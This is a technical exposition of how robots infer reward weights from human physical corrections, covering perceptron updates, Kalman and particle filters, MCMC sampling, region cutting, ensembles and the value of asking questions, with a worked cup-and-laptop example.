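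The perceptron's step size, α, also does not depend on how certain the robot is. A robot should change its weights less in response to each push as it becomes more certain, but the perceptron gives the fiftieth push as much influence as the first. Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter replaces α with a matrix that depends on the current uncertainty.

### How the update performed with people

The single estimate can still produce useful behaviour. In simulation, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that learns this estimate with one that bends its path in response to each push but learns nothing about the reward. The simulated person wanted the coffee to stay clear of a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The other robot needed more corrections and more effort because each push fixed only part of the path.

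The 2017 experiment tested this update with ten participants. They used less force and less time with a learning robot than with one that merely yielded. Losey and colleagues report that, on a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot 5.10 for needing little correction and the yielding robot 1.25. For collaboration, the ratings were 4.80 and 1.80, respectively.

The learning robot scored slightly lower on one predictability question (4.70 against 4.90) and slightly higher on another (3.70 against 3.10), but neither difference was statistically significant. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to switch the robot into another mode. The method can cause this because a small change in the weights can make a different route the best one, and the planner then changes the whole remaining path. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, so other users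 might find such changes harder to follow.

### Learning what the person did not mean

When several weights are unknown, the perceptron also learns from changes that the person made by accident. In the example at the start of this section, the user pushed the cup away from the laptop, which also happened to lower the table count. The comparison below evaluates the three earlier coffee routes under the resulting weights and under the weights the robot would have if it had updated only the laptop weight.

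| Learned weights | Straight over the laptop | Detour across the table | Wide detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop −1.2, table −0.6 | −1.58 | −1.18 | −1.00 |
| Laptop −1.2, table 0 | −1.46 | −0.82 | −1.00 |

If the robot updates both weights, it takes the wide detour. A user with a table weight of +0.2 would have preferred the route across the table and gets 0.22 less reward from the detour. If the robot updates only the laptop weight, it takes the route across the table. A user with a table weight of −1 then gets 0.50 less reward than from the wide detour and has to push the robot again.

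Losey and colleagues call the usual update all-at-once learning and propose one-at-a-time learning as an alternative. It assumes that a person intends to change only one feature at any moment, though they may change a different one a moment later. In principle, the robot would work out how changing each weight in turn would shift the feature counts of its best trajectory, then choose the weight whose shift best matches the push. This takes too long during an interaction, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then finds the feature whose count changed most and updates only that feature's weight.

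The comparison works only if all features have similar scales. If a designer measured closeness to the table in units that produced larger numbers, the robot would interpret more pushes as being about the table. The simplifying assumption is also doubtful when objects are close together, because a stronger dislike of the laptop would also move the best path away from the table.

A simulation compared one-at-a-time learning with all-at-once learning for a person who wanted the cup nearer the table. The two methods behaved identically when the simulated person's corrections were perfect. When the corrections included random errors and a tendency to pull the cup towards the person's own body, the person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps with all-at-once learning and 3.56 with one-at-a-time learning. Some of the corrections under all-at-once learning were needed to undo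 what the robot had wrongly learned about keeping close to the person. Real people could benefit less from one-at-a-time learning, because the simulated bias was the kind of error it is meant to filter out.

Twelve people took part in a second experiment, which tested both learning methods on each of two tasks. In one task the arm carried a cup too high above the table. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's reward included path length, height above the table and cup angle in both tasks. Participants knew which learning method the robot was using.

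| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of final weights with the true ones | No clear difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Height on the final learned path | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
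| Force and time spent pushing | No clear difference | No clear difference |

One-at-a-time learning did worse on height than all-at-once learning in the task where only the height was wrong. This is surprising, because the one-at-a-time rule assumes that a person wants to change a single feature, which was true in this task. The result may be because lowering the cup often tilted it as well. Whenever the tilt was the larger change, the robot would have updated the angle and discarded the information about height. All-at-once learning would have used both changes, including the intended change in height.

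Participants felt that the one-at-a-time robot interpreted their corrections better and that they had less to undo. They did not feel more successful at teaching it, and the robot's actual motions were about equally good overall. The rule reduces one kind of error but can introduce another, because it doesn't measure how likely it is that the person meant both changes. A push that lowers two counts almost equally leads to the same firm choice as a push that clearly affects only one.

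### Making the update more robust

Later researchers have tried to make single estimates less sensitive to poor corrections. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, extend α-informative feedback beyond improved trajectories. They convert each piece of feedback, such as a steering correction or an instruction to avoid doors, into a loss function over the robot's possible actions. This loss may differ from the teacher's own, provided that its best action recovers at least a fraction κ of the teacher's loss. If some set of weights fits the feedback well, standard online learning then keeps the average regret within a constant times 1/(κ√T). For the preference perceptron, their general argument gives a bound that never shrinks, so they use Shivaswamy and Joachims's proof instead.

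One test of the approach used a simulated car that drove through houses, guided by programmed teachers. The car still performed well with moderate noise in the feedback, but when the noise was doubled it ignored the doors it was supposed to avoid. Teachers who intervened only after larger errors gave fewer corrections, and their cars followed the set path with little regard for stairs or chairs. This kind of learner stops improving once the teacher stops intervening, even if its weights are only good enough to avoid a correction.

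Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, change the update formula itself. They point out that a person who pushes too hard can make a robot swing between avoiding an object and approaching it. If e is the difference between the true weights and the current estimate, a step αg reduces the error only when

‖αg‖² < 2αe·g

With a single weight, a step improves the estimate only if it goes in the right direction and covers less than twice the remaining distance. If the true table weight is −1 and the estimate is −0.6, any change between 0 and −0.8 helps, and a larger drop makes the estimate worse. Because the perceptron's steps do not shrink as the robot learns, the same push can improve the estimate at the beginning and worsen it later.

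StROL adds a correction term, computed by a neural network, to the perceptron update. The designers train the network before the robot interacts with people, using simulated humans whose weights come from a prior and whose pushes include random errors. Training favours correction terms that satisfy the inequality for as many of these pushes as possible. In an example with a cup and a laptop, the robot could learn different things from nearly identical pushes under the original update. After training, one range of pushes taught the robot to avoid the laptop, and the opposite range taught it to ignore the laptop.

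In simulations with a robot arm, StROL had lower regret than the perceptron and one-at-a-time learning, even when the simulated people were noisier than those in training. With the wrong prior, it did no better than either. Twelve people then taught a real arm three tasks with a cup, a plate and a pitcher. Compared with one-at-a-time learning, StROL had lower regret, and participants spent less time correcting the robot and found it more intuitive to teach. One task required weights outside the training prior, but the main comparison averages over all three tasks, so it doesn't show how well the robot did on that one.

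StROL uses a probability distribution during training, but the robot keeps only one estimate while it works with a person. The distribution, which the pushes do not change, affects how far each push moves the estimate. If the learned term added to the original update is too strong, it can pull the estimate towards preferences that were common in training and prevent a user with unusual preferences from teaching the robot anything else. Mehta and colleagues therefore keep this term no larger than the original update, and they recommend giving it less influence when the designer has no reliable prior or model of how people correct the robot.

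## Keeping the whole posterior

A Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity from a series of noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position from radar readings. It stores a mean and a covariance and updates both after each measurement. Losey and O'Malley apply it to reward weights, treating each correction as a measurement. Their Gaussian posterior narrows as the robot learns, whereas the posterior underlying the preference perceptron stays the same width after any number of corrections.

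### Deriving the filter

The method starts from two equations:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + m

Φ(ξ_h) = Φ(ξ*(θ_t)) + n

The terms m and n are zero-mean Gaussian noise with covariances M and N. The first equation describes preferences that stay nearly constant from one correction to the next. Losey and O'Malley include the small change m, called process noise, because people may not know exactly what they want. The second equation is the noisy-optimum model, where ξ*(θ_t) is the best trajectory for the person's current weights.

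A standard Kalman filter requires the measurement to depend linearly on the hidden quantity, and the feature counts of the best trajectory usually don't depend linearly on the weights. The extended Kalman filter therefore uses a straight-line approximation around the current estimate θ̂:

Φ(ξ*(θ)) ≈ Φ(ξ*(θ̂)) + H(θ − θ̂)

Each entry of the Jacobian matrix H is the rate at which one feature count of the best trajectory changes as one weight changes. In the earlier example of a sideways push, a user with laptop weight −w prefers the cup at a distance of w/2, and the laptop count falls by one for each unit of distance. Lowering the laptop weight by 1 therefore lowers the laptop count of the best path by 0.5, so H is 0.5.

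Before a correction, the covariance of the weights is P + M. The robot expects to see the feature counts of its own plan, Φ(ξ_r), because that plan is the best trajectory for θ̂. The difference between the corrected counts and these expected counts has covariance H(P + M)Hᵀ + N, where Hᵀ is the transpose of H. The covariance between the weights and this difference is (P + M)Hᵀ. For Gaussian quantities, the best way to revise one after observing the other is to multiply the observed difference by the ratio of these two covariances:

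K = (P + M)Hᵀ [H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

θ̂_new = θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

P_new = (I − KH)(P + M)

The second line is the preference perceptron with the step size α replaced by a matrix K, the Kalman gain. The third line subtracts the uncertainty that the correction resolved.

For the sideways push, suppose the laptop weight starts with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 0.1 and there is no process noise. The gain is then 1.43. A 10 cm push lowers the laptop count by 1, so the estimate moves from 0 to −1.43 and the variance falls to 0.29. The push alone best supports a weight of −2, but the prior keeps the estimate closer to zero. By the tenth correction the gain has fallen to 0.19, so each push changes the estimate much less than the first did.

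With process noise, the gain stops falling because the robot always allows for some recent change in the person's preferences. If the variance of m is 0.01, the gain settles at about 0.29. A constant step size is therefore reasonable for a single weight that drifts, but with several weights, K also determines how evidence about one weight affects the estimates of the others. QuickLAP, by Abi Nader and colleagues, also multiplies the feature change by a covariance matrix, but that matrix does not narrow with each correction.

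The filter also needs a fixed scale for the weights, which can be set by holding the path-length weight at −1. Without one, H would show no effect when all the weights are scaled together, so corrections would never reduce the uncertainty in that direction.

### Why the simulations used an unscented filter

Losey and O'Malley present the extended filter because it is simpler to explain. In their simulations they use an unscented Kalman filter, which may perform better when the relation between weights and feature counts is nonlinear. For k weights, it usually runs the planner for 2k + 1 sets of weights spread around the current estimate. It then calculates means and covariances from the resulting feature counts, without a Jacobian.

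The three coffee routes show how a zero Jacobian can stop the extended filter from updating. Suppose the path-length weight is −1, the table weight is known to be 0, and the laptop weight has mean 0 and variance 1. The straight route is best for any laptop weight above about −0.29, and the detour across the table is best for weights somewhat below that. A small change in the laptop weight around 0 doesn't alter the best route, so H and the gain are both zero, and no correction changes the filter's mean or variance.

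One common version of the unscented filter would try laptop weights of 0, −1.73 and +1.73. At −1.73 the planner chooses the detour and the laptop count drops from 0.8 to 0.1, so the filter can now connect a lower weight with a lower count. If the user moves the cup onto the detour and the noise variance is 0.1, the estimate falls to −0.70, which is low enough for the robot to take the detour on its own.

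The unscented filter averages over several possible plans, so its expected laptop count here is 0.68, compared with 0.8 for the robot's current plan. Its update is therefore no longer exactly the perceptron's feature change multiplied by a matrix. The filter also has to run the planner several times per correction, which is easier between complete trajectories than while a person is holding the arm.

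### Two corrections, worked through

The following example has two unknown weights, for the laptop and the table. Both start with mean 0 and variance 1, and their errors are initially unrelated. The noise variance is 0.1 and there is no process noise. For simplicity, each correction gives a noisy value y for either one weight or the sum of both. The filter multiplies the gain by the difference between y and the value its current weights predict.

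The laptop is on the edge of the table, and the user pushes the cup away from both. This correction gives y = −1 and provides information only about the sum of the weights. The gain for each weight is 1/2.1, or 0.476, so the estimate becomes (−0.476, −0.476). Both weights now have variance 0.524, and their covariance is −0.476.

The variance of the sum has fallen from 2 to 0.095, but the variance of the difference is still 2. The robot has a fairly precise estimate of the user's combined dislike of the two objects but has learned nothing about how that dislike divides between them. Its estimate of the table weight is negative, but it still gives a 26% probability that the weight is positive, which would mean the user likes the cup to cross the table.

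Someone then moves the laptop away, so the robot carries the cup past only the table. The user pulls the cup over the table, which gives y = +0.8 for the table weight. The estimate predicted −0.476, so the difference is 1.276. The gains are 0.84 for the table weight and −0.76 for the laptop weight, so the filter revises both.

| | Kalman filter (laptop, table) | Fixed step of 0.476 (laptop, table) |
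|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After y = −1 for the sum | (−0.476, −0.476) | (−0.476, −0.476) |
| After y = +0.8 for the table | (−1.45, 0.60) | (−0.476, 0.131) |

The laptop weight falls even though the laptop was nowhere near the cup during the second correction. If the two weights add up to roughly −1 and the table weight is positive, the laptop weight must be lower than −1. Because the posterior retains the negative covariance after the first correction, evidence for a higher table weight also lowers the laptop weight. The probability that the user likes the table rises to 98%.

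The last column uses the same error-correcting rule with one fixed step. It matches the filter after the first correction, but then changes only the table weight, because the second correction involved only the table. Its two weights now add up to −0.345, far from the −1 that the user's first push indicated, so learning about the table has partly undone what the robot had learned about the sum.

The order of the corrections also affects the fixed-step rule. If the table correction comes first, the rule ends at (−0.657, −0.276), which implies that the user dislikes the table. The filter ends at (−1.45, 0.60) in either order.

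A robot could reach the filter's estimate without a covariance by storing both corrections and fitting the weights to them and the prior together. It can't discard the old corrections and keep only the estimate, because (−0.476, −0.476) doesn't show that the sum of the weights is well known and their difference is not. The covariance stores this information compactly, with k(k + 1)/2 separate entries for k weights, however many corrections the robot has received.

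### Width, correlation and shape

The point estimate in this example leaves out the width of the posterior and the correlation between the weights. A table weight estimated at −0.476 could easily be positive if its variance is 0.524, but is almost certainly negative if its variance is 0.01. The correlation was −0.91 after the first correction. Two separate variances would have shown that the robot was unsure about both weights, but not that it was sure about their sum. Without the correlation, the table correction would also not have changed the laptop weight.

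The Kalman filter also discards the posterior's shape by approximating it as a Gaussian, which has one peak, is symmetrical, and gives some probability to every possible weight. Suppose most users care about the laptop or the table but not both. A push that sets the sum of the two weights at −1 leaves two groups of likely weights, one near (−1, 0) and one near (0, −1). If the groups are equally probable, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance peaks at (−0.5, −0.5), which describes a user who mildly dislikes both.

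The Gaussian gives a probability of about 38% that the table weight lies between −0.75 and −0.25, but the actual posterior gives this range almost no probability. Checking the mean and covariance would not reveal the error, because both are correct. The fact that only two explanations are plausible would help a robot decide what to ask the user next.

Gaussians can also miss hard limits. Under the improvement model, the posterior ends abruptly at a flat boundary. A Gaussian fitted to it extends past the boundary and assigns some probability to the excluded weights. This is wrong if the person never makes mistakes, but it may be useful with real people, who sometimes do.

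### How much one correction can reveal

In the Kalman filter, a correction adds HᵀN⁻¹H, the information in the correction, to the inverse of the covariance. This term is large when the best trajectory is sensitive to the weights and the person's noise is small. It doesn't depend on the correction itself, so the posterior narrows by the same amount whether the push confirms the estimate or contradicts it.

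The exact exponential model gives another expression for the information. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the same calculation for complete demonstrations, where the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The slope of the log-likelihood is the difference between the feature counts in the demonstrations and those the current weights lead the robot to expect. For a correction under the exact effort model, the slope is

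Φ(ξ_h) − E[Φ]

where E[Φ] is the average feature count over all the corrections that a person with weights θ might have made. Differentiating once more removes Φ(ξ_h), which doesn't depend on θ, and leaves −Cov[Φ]. The information in a correction is therefore the covariance of the feature counts over the corrections the person might have made. Near the peak of the posterior,

P_new⁻¹ ≈ P⁻¹ + Cov[Φ]

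Suppose the laptop is on the edge of the table and the user is equally likely to leave the path alone or push the cup so that both counts fall by 0.4. Each count then has variance 0.04, and their covariance is also 0.04. Whichever option the user chooses, the matrix contains information about the sum of the weights but none about their difference.

If the laptop is far from the table and the user can lower either count, both, or neither, the variances are still 0.04 but the covariance is zero. The robot can now learn about both weights. Even a push that changes only the laptop count is evidence about the table, because the user could have lowered the table count too and did not. The approximated effort model does not use this evidence.

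With a prior variance of 1, the robot would need 25 such choices to halve its uncertainty about the laptop weight. If each option changed the count by 0.8 instead of 0.4, the count's variance would be four times as large and about six choices would be enough. Large differences between the available motions therefore matter more than a large number of small corrections.

A choice also reveals little when it was almost certain in advance. If the user's laptop weight were −10, and we ignore effort, the user would choose the 0.4 reduction about 98% of the time. The variance of the laptop count would then be only 0.003. The robot could tell that the user strongly dislikes the laptop route, but it could hardly distinguish a weight of −10 from one of −20.

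The two expressions for information agree in the exponential model. There, Cov[Φ] is both the variability of the person's corrections and the rate at which the expected counts change with the weights, so N and H both equal Cov[Φ], and HᵀN⁻¹H reduces to Cov[Φ]. But in the Kalman filter, the designer chooses N separately. If the chosen noise is a quarter of the real noise, the filter overstates the information in each correction by a factor of four.

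### Grids and particles

The simplest way to keep a posterior of any shape is to list possible sets of weights and store a probability for each. Losey and colleagues used this method to check how much they lose by using a point estimate. A simulated robot carried a cup that the person wanted closer to the table, and the table weight could be only 0 or 1. The correct value was 1, and the robot initially gave it a probability of 0.1.

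The robot that kept both probabilities learned faster than the one with a MAP estimate and needed correction at one fewer time step. When the simulated person behaved exactly as the observation model assumed, the normalized regret was 0.55 with the full distribution and 0.62 with the point estimate. Losey and colleagues consider this difference negligible compared with the gap between either robot and one that doesn't learn. But the test had only one unknown weight, so it could not measure the benefit of tracking correlations between weights, which produced most of the difference in the two-correction example.

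A grid also grows quickly with the number of weights. With 20 possible values per weight, two weights need 400 cells and seven need 1.28 billion. The robot has to calculate how probable the correction is under each cell's weights, and in the exact effort model each cell has its own normalizer Z(θ).

With a particle filter, the robot avoids doing most of this work on improbable weights. The filter keeps a few hundred or a few thousand particles, each of which is one possible set of weights with a probability attached. After each correction, the robot raises the probabilities of the particles that explain it well and lowers the rest. The particles can form two groups, a curved band or any other shape.

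*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) uses particles to represent a learner's belief. A teacher supplies pairs of trajectories and says which trajectory in each pair is better. Every weight vector has length one, and each comparison rules out half of the space of weights, as a correction does under the improvement model.

They point out that a single constraint can give the robot exactly the right average direction and still leave it very uncertain. If the constraint points along the true weights, the remaining weight vectors spread evenly around the true direction, and the errors on opposite sides cancel. A robot that planned with this average would choose the best trajectory but have no reason to be confident in that choice. A slightly different constraint would have given it a slightly wrong direction with the same uncertainty.

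Mirenzi and Admoni therefore don't rescale the average to length one before comparing it with the true weights. With a uniform prior, the average of the remaining vectors has length 0.5 for three features and 0.26 for ten. These averages are short because the vectors are widely spread, and rescaling them would give a perfect score of 1 in both cases.

They measure progress in bits. A constraint that removes half the probability provides one bit, and one that removes three quarters provides two. Bits from successive constraints add up. After ten bits, only about one in a thousand of the original particles remains, so a filter that started with 10,000 would have about ten. Particle filters usually replace the lost particles with slightly altered copies of the survivors, but this doesn't help much if no survivor is near the true weights.

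### Sampling from the posterior

A robot can also draw new sets of weights from the posterior instead of revising a fixed collection. This approach dates back to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. Its algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with one reward function, proposes a small change, and compares the posterior probabilities of the old and new versions.

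In the usual form of this procedure, the sampler always accepts a proposal that is more probable than the current weights and sometimes accepts a less probable one. If a proposal is a third as probable, for example, the sampler accepts it a third of the time. After many steps, the sampler has visited each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The comparison uses only a ratio, so the constant that makes the posterior add up to one cancels, but the normalizer Z(θ) in the effort model does not, because it depends on the weights.

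Each step can be slow because the basic method has to solve a planning problem every time it tests a reward function, to find out how good each action would be (Bajgar, Abate and Gatsis, 2024, *Walking The Values In Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If planning took a tenth of a second, ten thousand steps would take about 17 minutes, which might be acceptable overnight but not during a correction. Bajgar and colleagues propose another sampler, ValueWalk, to reduce this computation, and compare it with PolicyWalk on several control tasks.

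Samples can represent a posterior with two separate peaks, but a sampler that moves in small steps may never cross the improbable region between them. If it starts near the weights of a user who dislikes only the laptop, it may return thousands of similar samples and none for a user who dislikes only the table. Its results would look more certain than a Gaussian's and could be further from the truth. Running several samplers from different starting points makes this failure easier to detect.

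### Regions cut by corrections

Some methods record only which weights are still possible, without giving them different probabilities. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) use only the direction of each correction, not its size. They assume that a small movement in that direction would improve the motion, even if the person's push went too far. The robot doesn't need to guess the person's complete intended trajectory, so its conclusions don't depend on how far along the path it spreads the effect of a push.

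Under the robot's current guess of the weights, its planned motion is already the best nearby one, so no small push would improve it. If a person's push does improve the motion for them, the true weights must lie on one side of a flat boundary that passes through the guess. The robot discards all weights on the other side and chooses a new guess from the rest.

If the guess is near the edge of the region, a correction might remove only a sliver. Jin and colleagues therefore fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside the region and use its centre as the guess. With r weights, each correction then leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the previous volume, which is half for two weights and 90% for ten. With ten weights, up to 12% of the original volume could remain after 20 corrections.

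In an example with a simulated pendulum and four weights between 0 and 5, they calculate that 55 corrections are enough to reduce the region to the volume of a four-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2. A region with such a small volume can still be long in one direction, so the guess may be far from the true weights, although they interpret the small volume as a sign that it is close. In two dimensions, for example, a region 4 units long and 0.01 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 0.2. A robot that has learned the sum of the laptop and table weights but not their difference has a long, thin region like this. The lengths of the ellipsoid's axes would show the problem, as would a covariance matrix.

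Cutting also depends heavily on correct feedback. Jin and colleagues let the robot average several pushes before each cut, so individual pushes can be wrong as long as their average points in a useful direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that one false comparison between two trajectories permanently removes the true reward from the region.

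Their remedy is to collect answers in batches and assume that up to a chosen fraction of each batch may be false. If a batch has ten answers and two may be wrong, the robot keeps every set of weights that agrees with at least eight. The method doesn't need to identify the false answers, but it learns more slowly because it also keeps many wrong weights. It can also discard the correct weights if more answers are false than the designer allowed for.

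If the robot keeps a region of possible weights and the person's preferences are not among those it considers, the cuts may eventually leave the region empty. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) uses this to let a robot report, after a limited number of corrections, that its set of hypotheses is wrong. A Kalman filter given the same contradictory corrections would still return a mean and a covariance, which would hide the problem.

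### Ensembles of reward models

A full covariance matrix or a grid is impractical for a reward function that is a neural network with thousands of weights. The batch cutting of Xie and colleagues can handle such a network because it samples candidate reward functions that match enough of the answers in each batch, instead of describing the region's boundaries directly. Mehta and Losey more simply train three networks independently on the same demonstrations, corrections and preferences. The robot plans with their average score and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If all three score the detour across the table higher than the wide detour, the robot is confident about that comparison. If one of them scores the wide detour higher, the robot needs more feedback.

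Mehta and Losey present this training as the counterpart of a Bayesian calculation used when the features are known. In that calculation, the robot multiplies the prior by a likelihood for each kind of feedback, so a demonstration, a push and a stated preference can all narrow the same posterior. In the ensemble, each kind of feedback adds a term to the training loss, and the robot retrains all three networks after every new input.

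The ensemble measures uncertainty about motions, which is often what the robot needs, because two networks with very different weights can rank the same routes identically. But the disagreement comes from training the networks separately from different random starting weights, and it isn't guaranteed to match a posterior probability. With three networks, the share that ranks one route above another can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the corrections never separated the laptop from the table, all three networks might learn to avoid both, and the ensemble would then show little uncertainty about a preference the user had never expressed.

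## When a single estimate is enough and when it is not

A robot can be very unsure about the table weight and still have no use for that fact. Suppose it has to choose one route now, it wants the highest expected reward, and it will learn nothing more about the user. The expected reward of a trajectory ξ under the posterior is

E[θ·Φ(ξ)] = E[θ]·Φ(ξ)

The feature counts depend only on the trajectory, so averaging the reward over the possible weights gives the same result as computing the reward from the average weights. The robot therefore needs only the posterior mean, E[θ]. In the earlier example with a mean table weight of −0.28, the route across the table is worth −1.07 whether the robot averages the two possible weights or the two possible rewards. The robot would rank every route in the same order if the posterior were much wider but had the same mean.

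Ramachandran and Amir proved a general version of this in 2007 for a robot choosing a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every state. They defined a policy's loss as the value it gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward. They showed that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward function. The robot still needs the posterior to compute that average, but it can then discard the posterior and keep only the average.

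Control engineers have a related principle called certainty equivalence. In the standard case, a system has linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a cost that is quadratic in its state and in the control effort. The best controller estimates the state and then acts exactly as it would if the estimate were certain. A Kalman filter can supply the estimate, and it needs a covariance to weigh each new measurement, but the controller uses only the mean. The same thing happens if a user wants the cup at a distance θ from the laptop and the reward for holding it at distance d is −(d − θ)². If θ has mean m and variance v, the expected reward is

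−(d − m)² − v

The uncertainty lowers the reward of every distance by the same amount, so the best choice is d = m however large v is.

When a planner searches many routes, the one with the highest measured reward is often one that the robot has overestimated. The posterior mean corrects for this, so a planner that uses it needs no extra allowance for the overestimation. Suppose the true rewards of 100 routes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the robot measures each reward with an error of variance 1. On average, the route with the highest measured reward has a measured reward of about 3.5 but a true reward of only about 1.8. Its posterior mean also averages about 1.8, because combining each measurement with the prior halves it. The correction is only as accurate as the prior and the noise model.

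Losey and O'Malley's method for planning under uncertainty is consistent with this argument. They point out that a risk-neutral robot plans with the mean estimate and ignores the covariance.

Anyone who wants a robot to keep its uncertainty has to show that doing so will change how the robot acts. The best action under some reasonably probable weights must differ from the best action under the mean weights, and the robot must be able to use that information, for example by asking a question or interpreting a later correction better. The benefit must also justify the extra computation.

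### The most probable weights and the average weights

The argument above supports keeping the posterior mean, but most robots that learn from corrections keep the MAP estimate, which can be far from the mean if the posterior is not Gaussian. Suppose the table weight is +0.2 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, perhaps because a few users leave important papers on the table. The MAP estimate is +0.2, so a robot using it crosses the table. The mean is −0.82, which gives that route an expected reward of −1.39, compared with −1.00 for the wide detour. Crossing is the right choice for nine users out of ten, but for the tenth it is 5.9 worse than the detour. Averaged over all ten users, it is 0.39 worse per trip.

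The MAP estimate also depends on how the designer parameterizes the weights. Let w be the size of the laptop weight, and suppose log w has a Gaussian posterior with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of log w peaks at 0, where w = 1, but the density of w itself peaks at 0.37. The expected reward depends on the mean of w, which is 1.65 under either parameterization.

The mean has a weakness too, because it depends on how the designer scales the weights. The calculation for the user with the papers held the path-length weight at −1. If the designer instead scales every possible weight vector to length one, the vector containing −10 shrinks by a factor of about 10 and the one containing +0.2 by about 2. The unhappy tenth user now counts for much less in the average, so the robot crosses the table, with an expected advantage of 0.03.

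Fixing the path-length weight assumes that a unit of path matters equally to every possible user, while fixing the length of the weight vector limits how strongly any user can care overall. Corrections that show only which routes a person prefers cannot be used to choose between these conventions, because each user's preferences are the same under both. A robot can recalculate the mean under another convention if it has stored the posterior, but not if it has stored only the mean.

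### Thresholds and bad outcomes

Averaging the weights also fails when the reward is not linear in the unknown quantity. Suppose the user wants the cup to stay at least θ from the laptop. The reward drops by 1 if the cup comes closer than that, and by 0.1 for each 10 cm of distance because the path is longer. If θ is equally likely to be 10 cm or 30 cm, its mean is 20 cm.

| Distance the robot keeps | Expected reward |
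|---|---|
| 10 cm | −0.6 |
| 20 cm | −0.7 |
| 30 cm | −0.3 |

The mean gives the worst of these three results, because at 20 cm the robot takes a longer path and is still too close for half of the possible users. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem still holds here, but it requires averaging the reward at each distance, not the threshold. Neural networks raise the same problem. Averaging the parameters of several networks does not generally produce a network that outputs their average score, so Mehta and Losey's robot averages the scores instead.

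A robot may also have reason to avoid bad outcomes even when the average outcome is good. Suppose crossing the table is worth 0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.724, and going around it is worth exactly 0. A risk-neutral robot crosses. A robot that subtracts one standard deviation from each average scores the crossing at −0.62 and goes around, but to do this it needs the standard deviations as well as the averages.

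It is debatable whether robots should be averse to risk in this way. If the weights already reflect how much the person minds a spill, the expected reward accounts for it, and extra caution counts it twice. But a correction to a route whose outcome is clear reveals little about the person's attitude to risk. The case for caution is stronger when the designer doubts the accuracy of the weights or the posterior.

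### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot can ask the user about the table before it moves. After the first push in the earlier Kalman filter example, the table weight had a mean of −0.476 and a standard deviation of 0.724. Let the route around the table be worth 0. Crossing the table saves 0.3 in path length and adds 1 to the table count, so it is worth 0.3 + θ_table, which is −0.176 at the mean weight. The posterior is Gaussian, so the MAP estimate equals the mean, and the robot would choose the detour using either one.

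If the user first tells the robot the true weight, it can choose the better route in every case. The value of the answer is the expected reward with it minus the expected reward without it:

E[max(0, 0.3 + θ_table)] − max(0, 0.3 + E[θ_table]) ≈ 0.21 − 0

The probability that crossing is better is about 40%, and when it is better, the average gain is about 0.52. Multiplying these gives 0.21. A robot that treats −0.476 as certain gets 0 for both terms. It calculates no benefit from asking, because no answer it considers possible would change its route.

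The robot should therefore ask whenever the interruption would bother the user less than 0.21 units of extra path. It doesn't need to learn the exact weight, because the answer affects only one route. Asking "Shall I go across the table?" is worth just as much, as long as the user answers correctly. If the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, regardless of the weight, the question is worth about 0.15 units. At an error rate of about 35%, it is worth nothing.

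The value also depends on whether the uncertainty is large enough to change the decision.

| Mean table weight | Standard deviation | Value of a truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
| −0.476 | 0.724 | 0.21 |
| −0.476 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| −2.3 | 0.724 | Less than 0.001 |

The first and last rows have the same standard deviation, but in the last row the table weight is so low on average that the user would almost certainly prefer the detour. A robot that asked about whichever weight was most uncertain would waste the user's time in this case. But an answer that holds for ten similar trips is worth ten times as much, so a question can be worth asking even when the benefit on the first trip alone would not justify it.

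In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) apply the idea to robots that learn while they work. The robot occasionally shows a person two possible actions and asks which is better. Their method chooses what to ask and when to ask it to maximize the expected value of asking. They designed it partly because existing methods often require frequent feedback that is too complicated for people to give reliably.

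### Later corrections and the cost of finding out

Uncertainty also matters if the user will correct the robot again. Suppose two robots both estimate the table weight at −0.476, but one has a standard deviation of 0.724 and the other 0.1. They choose the same route, because the standard deviation does not affect this choice. The user then pulls each robot's cup over the table, which gives a reading of +0.8 with a noise variance of 0.1. The first robot's estimate rises to 0.60, so it crosses the table next time. The second robot's estimate rises only to −0.36, so it keeps going around.

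As in the control problem, the robot needs the covariance for learning but not for choosing a route. This is no longer true when the robot's choice affects what it will learn. Suppose the robot makes two trips, cannot ask questions, and will learn nothing about the table by going around it. If it crosses the table on the first trip, it will learn from the user's reaction whether crossing is better. Going around twice is worth 0. The first crossing is worth -0.176 on average but makes the second trip worth 0.21, for a total of about 0.03. With ten trips, the total is about 1.7. The robot should therefore start with a route that it expects to be slightly worse, but it cannot determine this from the posterior mean alone.

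A full posterior does not help a robot decide when to gather information if the planning method ignores the value of that information. In the two-trip problem, the QMDP approximation values crossing first at 0.03 and going around first at 0.21, because it assumes that the robot will know the weight by the second trip in either case. The robot therefore goes around and learns nothing about the weight.

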